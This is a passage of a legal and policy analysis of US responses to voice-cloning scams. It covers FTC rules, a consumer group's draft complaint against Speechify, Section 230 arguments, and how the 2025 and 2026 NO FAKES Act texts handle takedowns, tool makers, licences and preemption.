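### Requests for the FTC and the states to act

A specific rule would solve part of the money problem. In March 2024 the FTC issued a rule against impersonating governments and businesses, and proposed extending it to individuals. The proposal would also cover suppliers that "knew or had reason to know" that someone would use their goods or services for impersonation. According to Ferguson, the agency dropped an earlier version without this condition after commenters warned that it would make unwitting suppliers strictly liable. The new wording matches the standard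 he accepts. But the proposal has stalled, so the existing rule does not cover a caller who merely pretends to be someone's grandson.

Consumer Reports also petitioned the FTC and state attorneys general to investigate whether the voice-cloning companies were already breaking consumer-protection law. Brookman told the senators that the petition had 55,000 signatures, and it had more than 75,000 by the time Consumer Reports delivered it. The signatures show public support for an investigation but don't strengthen the legal argument.

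The Consumer Federation of America gave enforcers a more detailed case in its July 2026 draft complaint against Speechify. It applied the unfairness test to the company's failure to verify customers' identities and speakers' consent, and argued that better checks were affordable. It also said that Speechify had known about the problem since at least the Consumer Reports study, which makes it harder for the company to plead ignorance. But the main complaint does not identify anyone who lost money to a scam made with Speechify, the same kind of gap the FTC found in the Rytr case. The federation's tests do show that the product will read out known scam scripts, which is some evidence that injury is likely.

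The deception claims depend less on what customers do. The federation argued that Speechify's script prompt makes people believe the company verifies consent when it does not. That argument fits the current FTC's stated willingness to act against companies that mislead consumers about their AI. Its weakness is that the prompt is shown to customers, not to the people who lose money to a scam. The federation answered that honest customers would trust the product less if they knew the company did not verify consent.

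The federation also objected to Speechify's marketing, which is the company's responsibility rather than its users'. Speechify advertised a "Barack Obama voice simulator", for which the federation found no evidence of permission, and told customers they could "clone anyone's voice in seconds".

Speechify might defend itself with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of content that someone else provided. Brookman mentioned this law only when discussing platforms that host illegal material. The Consumer Federation of America argued that it does not protect Speechify, because a company loses the protection for content it helps to create. Speechify generates new speech from a short clip and text that the user supplies. The federation also relied on *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), in which the Ninth Circuit allowed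 a claim over the design of Snapchat's speed filter because the claim did not depend on treating the company as a publisher.

The federation has the stronger argument here. Speechify could answer that the user chooses both the voice and the words, but much of the deception lies in the sound of the voice, which the company's software generates. Qchex is less helpful than it might seem because, as Goldman noted, the court never mentioned Section 230, although the whole service ran on information from users.

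Some of the federation's supporting points are weaker. It quoted the part of Section 230 that lets states enforce laws consistent with the section, but left out the next sentence, which bars liability under inconsistent state laws. It also cited the exception for federal criminal law, which would not apply to a civil case brought by the FTC or a state. None of the court decisions it relied on concerned speech generated by AI.

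## The NO FAKES Act and the other laws he asked for

Brookman told the senators that Congress could settle the question by writing AI tool makers' duties into law. The bill they had met to discuss, the NO FAKES Act, would give people a right over computer-made copies of themselves, but it would place few duties on the companies whose products make them.

### How the 2025 bill would work

The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2025* (2025) would give everyone a federal property right over digital replicas of their voice and appearance. A digital replica is a new, highly realistic, computer-generated version of a readily identifiable real person. People could license this right but not sell it during their lifetime, and their heirs could keep it for up to 70 years after their death. Senators Chris Coons, Blackburn, Klobuchar and Thom Tillis introduced the bill, S. 1367, on 9 April 2025.

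Someone who found an unauthorised replica online could notify the platform, which would have to remove it as soon as feasible. Sites built around users' uploads would also have to use digital fingerprints to block later copies of the same file. A platform that did all this would owe nothing, but one that made no good-faith effort could owe up to $750,000 per work. Section 230 would not protect that platform, because the bill counts as intellectual-property law, which Section 230 does not affect.

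The person copied could also sue anyone who knowingly made the replica public. An individual found liable would owe at least $5,000 per work. The bill exempts news, documentaries, commentary, satire and parody, among other uses, unless the replica is sexually explicit.

Coons told the hearing that the bill could help "keep the public safe from scams". That is plausible for fake celebrity endorsements, which the celebrity could have removed before more people saw them, but much less so for the grandparent scam. The bill covers replicas made available to the public, and a phone call to one grandmother probably does not qualify. Even if it did, the right would belong to the grandson whose voice the scammer copied, so the grandmother who lost the money could not sue under the bill, and the grandson would first have to find the caller.

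### Brookman's position

In his written statement, Brookman concluded that the NO FAKES Act "could be an effective solution with additional targeted amendments". He welcomed the new right it would create and the stronger incentive for platforms to remove replicas. He did not mention the bill in his spoken opening. When Klobuchar asked what agencies needed "even outside of this bill", he said he would like Congress to consider legislation on tools. He suggested that if a product could be used only for harm, "maybe there should be responsibilities" on the company to prevent it.

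Brookman had four objections to the 2025 bill. In May 2026 the sponsors introduced a revised bill, S. 4591, and on 18 June the Judiciary Committee approved a substitute amendment that replaced its entire text. The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) prints both the introduced text and the substitute. The table compares the 2025 bill with the text the committee approved.

| Brookman's objection | 2025 bill | 2026 committee text |
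|---|---|---|
| No counter-notice for people whose posts are removed | None; a platform could safely restore a post if the uploader sued within 14 days | Counter-notice added, with a notarised signature; restoring the post is optional |
| Penalty for dishonest takedown requests as low as $5,000 | At least $25,000 per notice | Same minimum; complainants must also consider the speech exemptions |
| Tool makers' exemption too broad, given the preemption of state law | Covers all but a narrow class of tools | Same test, with an extra exemption for companies that act once they know of a violation |
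| Weak protection against being tricked or coerced into signing | Written licence of up to 10 years, signed by the person or a representative | Living adults must sign for themselves |

### Contesting a removal

Brookman worried that people could use the bill to remove genuine material. For example, a voter might post a real recording of a mayor making a damaging remark, and the mayor might tell the platform it is a deepfake. Under copyright law, the voter could answer a takedown with a counter-notice, but the 2025 bill offered only a lawsuit against the mayor, which few people could afford to bring within two weeks. Under the fingerprint rule, one false notice might also block other people's copies of the recording.

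The 2026 text adds a counter-notice but makes it hard to use. The voter must sign on paper in front of a notary, give an address and telephone number, swear to the claim under penalty of perjury and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court. The mayor can sign the original complaint electronically. The Free Speech Coalition's *NO FAKES Act of 2026 (US S.4591)* (2026) notes that copyright law also accepts electronic signatures on counter-notices.

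The platform then chooses whether to restore the recording. If it does, it must send the mayor the counter-notice and wait at least 14 days, so the recording could stay down until after an election. *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*, Donaldson's (2026) summary for the law firm Holland & Knight, describes restoration as automatic if nobody sues. The bill's text doesn't support that reading, because the provision applies only where the platform "opts to replace" the material. Under copyright law, a platform that ignores a valid counter-notice loses some protection against claims by the user, which gives it a reason to restore posts. The 2026 bill has no equivalent. The sponsors have therefore answered Brookman's objection in form, but an ordinary user would still be at a disadvantage.

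### The penalty for false notices

Brookman's second objection misstates the penalty for a dishonest takedown request. He said it could be "as low as $5,000", but the 2025 bill already set a minimum of $25,000 per notice, or the actual damages if higher. He may have taken the figure from the 2024 version, or confused it with the $5,000 that an individual would owe for posting an unauthorised replica.

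His underlying concern still holds after the correction. A rich complainant might accept a $25,000 penalty to get an embarrassing video taken down. The same minimum penalty now applies to false counter-notices, and it is much more frightening to a student who posted a clip than to a celebrity's lawyers.

The 2026 text improves the rule in one respect. The 2025 bill required complainants to review in good faith whether the material was a digital replica. The new text also requires them to consider whether an exemption applies, and treats a failure to do so as a knowing misrepresentation. A politician who demanded the removal of an obvious parody without considering the parody exemption would risk the penalty.

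### The exemption for tool makers

This objection matters most to Brookman's wider case, and the sponsors did not meet it. Both versions make a company liable for offering a replica-making tool only if the tool falls into at least one of these groups:

- The company designed it primarily to copy specifically identified people without permission.
- It has little other commercial purpose.
- The company markets it for that use, or knowingly works with someone who does.

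A general cloning service would probably fall outside all of them because it copies whichever voice the customer supplies and has legitimate uses. Neither version requires a consent check, so a company could keep relying on customers to tick a box.

A cloning company would most likely become liable through its marketing. Speechify's "Barack Obama voice simulator" might create liability because, unlike its promise to "clone anyone's voice", it named a real person. But Obama, rather than scam victims, would have the right to sue, and the minimum award against such a company would be $25,000 per product. The 2026 text also exempts a company that isn't an online service if it promptly removes the offending material once it knows of a violation. A cloning company could probably use that exemption, which makes the protection for tool makers slightly broader than the one Brookman criticised.

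Congress could meet his objection by limiting the exemption to companies that take reasonable steps to confirm consent. Brookman did not propose any wording.

He was also concerned that the bill would stop states from filling the gap, but its text is narrower than his phrase "broad preemption" suggests. It overrides state claims that protect a person's voice and likeness against digital replicas "in an expressive work", a phrase that may not cover a scam call. It preserves state laws and court-made rules that existed on 2 January 2025, including those on replica-making tools. According to Donaldson, Tennessee's ELVIS Act, a 2024 law protecting people's voices and likenesses, would survive. The general consumer-protection laws that state attorneys general might use against a cloning company would very probably survive too.

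The danger is to future state laws. If a state passed a law letting residents sue companies that clone voices without checking consent, those companies could argue that the federal law preempted it. The sponsors encourage that reading by listing "preempting future state laws regulating digital replicas" among the bill's effects.

### Signing away a voice

The 2025 bill already contained some safeguards for people who license their replicas. A licence had to be in writing, describe the intended uses with reasonable precision and last no more than ten years. A child's licence could last no more than five years and needed court approval. Glazier, speaking for the record labels, told Blackburn that these rules did "a very good job of preventing abuse".

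The committee's text closes one gap by requiring a living adult to sign the licence personally, rather than through a manager or agent. It also prevents creditors from taking the right through bankruptcy or a court order. The rules on signatures and licence length do not apply where a union agreement covers digital replicas.

The changes protect people less if they sign without understanding the terms. At the hearing, Senator Josh Hawley questioned Carlos about users who let YouTube share their uploads for AI training by accepting its terms of service. She replied that YouTube shared data "in accordance with our agreements". A company could seek a replica licence in much the same way. The bill does not require plain language, a separate document or a period in which to withdraw. It does require a specific description of the uses, which should rule out the vaguest contracts. But a company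 could keep using a replica made under a valid licence after the licence expired, as long as it followed the original terms.

### The argument about free speech

Glazier argued that the bill was balanced because it based liability on what a platform could control. A platform may not know what its users post, so it should remove the material when notified and face no liability. If the platform's own employee uploads a replica, the company could have prevented the harm and should answer for it in court. He argued that this arrangement would reduce litigation and spare victims from sending repeated notices about the same file.

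Coons asked Carlos about the claim that platforms would remove too much content for fear of lawsuits. She replied that the exemptions for parody, satire and news had made YouTube comfortable endorsing the bill. She had also said that YouTube reviewed notices case by case, and that a single federal framework would be easier to follow than a patchwork of laws.

The exemptions matter in court, but they do not fully answer Coons's question. A platform keeps its guaranteed protection only if it removes what a valid notice identifies. If it leaves up a video that it considers satire and a court disagrees, it could owe $25,000 or more. Both versions reduce that risk for a platform that reasonably believed the material wasn't a digital replica, but not for one that reasonably believed a replica was satire. Removing the video is therefore safer in a doubtful case, even for a company that values open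 debate.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, makes a more basic objection in *NO FAKES Act* (2024), which discusses an earlier version of the bill. The group argues that the First Amendment protects many uses of other people's images in news, commentary and art, and that these uses require neither payment nor permission. The American Civil Liberties Union and NetChoice, a technology trade association, also oppose the legislation.

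Republicans Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt raised free-speech concerns, but the Judiciary Committee, on which they sit, approved the bill unanimously by voice vote. Donaldson reports that senators who doubted whether the bill protected "legitimate first amendment speech" agreed to work with the sponsors before it reached the Senate floor.

Supporters point to the bill's revisions. The Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026) describes the counter-notice as a way "to better protect Americans' free speech rights" and highlights a new exemption for libraries, archives and research institutions. *Senate & House Reintroduce Bill to Combat AI Deepfakes*, from Glazier's RIAA, makes the same case for the counter-notice. The argument is less persuasive because platforms would not have to act on a valid counter-notice.

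### Where the bill stands

The 2026 bill has 16 Senate sponsors from both parties. Its endorsers include OpenAI, YouTube and TikTok. At the 2025 hearing, Coons had named TikTok and Meta as companies that had yet to come forward. Meta is not on the June 2026 list of endorsers, and neither is Consumer Reports, which appears to have taken no public position on the new text.

The bill went onto the Senate's calendar on 24 June 2026, the last action listed by BillTrack50 (2026), a website that tracks legislation. In December, it still appears to be waiting for a vote there. The House Judiciary Committee had not taken up the companion bill when Donaldson wrote in June. If neither chamber acts before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill. *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026), by the law firm Manatt, had suggested that this version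 might have the strongest chance yet of becoming law.

### Labels, privacy, whistleblowers and education

Brookman also wanted companies to label AI-generated content, both visibly and with hidden marks such as watermarks. For AI phone calls, he favoured a spoken statement at the start. He argued that people deserve to know whether what they see or hear is real. But he admitted that criminals would leave out the labels, strip the hidden marks or move to open-source tools. He still saw some benefit in a requirement for people the law might deter. It would help with an advertiser who wants to stay within the law, but would hardly affect a caller already committing fraud.

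Congress has not passed a general labelling requirement. The NO FAKES Act does not contain one, and labelling an unauthorised replica would not excuse it under the Act. California had passed a law requiring large AI providers to embed hidden marks and offer detection tools, but it later delayed the law's start until August 2026.

He argued for a privacy law because scammers are more convincing when they know personal details, which data brokers collect and sell. He asked for a data minimisation rule that would let companies collect and keep only what they reasonably need to provide what the customer requested. This would make it harder for scammers to research a false story about a grandson's college or car, though it would not affect what families post publicly. The United States still appears to have no comprehensive federal privacy law.

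Brookman wanted legal protection, and perhaps rewards, for employees who reveal wrongdoing, because AI systems are hard for outsiders to test. He supported limits on non-disclosure agreements and pointed to the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which senators had introduced the week before the hearing and which does not appear to have become law. California enacted protections in September 2025 for some employees of the largest AI developers, but these focus on catastrophic risks and would do little for someone at a small voice-cloning company. This gap matters in fraud cases because regulators now lack evidence that companies knew about scams, and an employee who had seen a company ignore complaints could supply it.

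He asked Congress to pay for a public-awareness campaign, since many people do not realise how convincing fake content has become. Consumer Reports already supported Pause Take9, which encourages people to stop for nine seconds before acting on an urgent message. Brookman reported that it had reached more than 42 million consumers, but he gave no evidence that it had changed their behaviour. His statement also cited Consumer Reports surveys showing that use of good cybersecurity practices had stayed fairly flat for three years. Congress does not appear to have funded the campaign he wanted.

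### The moratorium on state AI laws

Brookman's clearest success was the failure of the House's proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. He objected that states had passed relatively few such laws, that most of them addressed real harms, and that the House offered no federal protection in their place. Blackburn took a similar view at the hearing, saying "we can't call for a moratorium" until Congress passed a law that would override the states' own.

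On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 for Blackburn's amendment to remove the moratorium from the budget bill. Tillis, who sponsored the NO FAKES Act with her, cast the only vote against. Brookman was one of many opponents of the moratorium, including state officials from both parties, so his testimony can't be given much credit for the result.

Later in 2025, Republican leaders tried and failed to add a similar measure to the annual defence bill. On 11 December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening some states with the loss of federal broadband money. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the order also called for legislation.

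Senator Marsha Blackburn then began working on a federal replacement. A draft AI bill from her office had sections on preemption and on information about where content came from. In June 2026, ArcaMax carried a report that she was leading negotiations with the White House over a wider package that would override some state laws on AI and child safety. She called the NO FAKES Act "a critical component" of a single national set of AI rules.

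This is closer to her position at the hearing than it may look, since she had objected to removing state protections without a federal substitute. But the NO FAKES Act would be a poor substitute for state protections against voice-cloning scams. If Congress combined it with wider preemption, most cloning companies would have no new federal duty to check consent, and states might lose the power to impose one.
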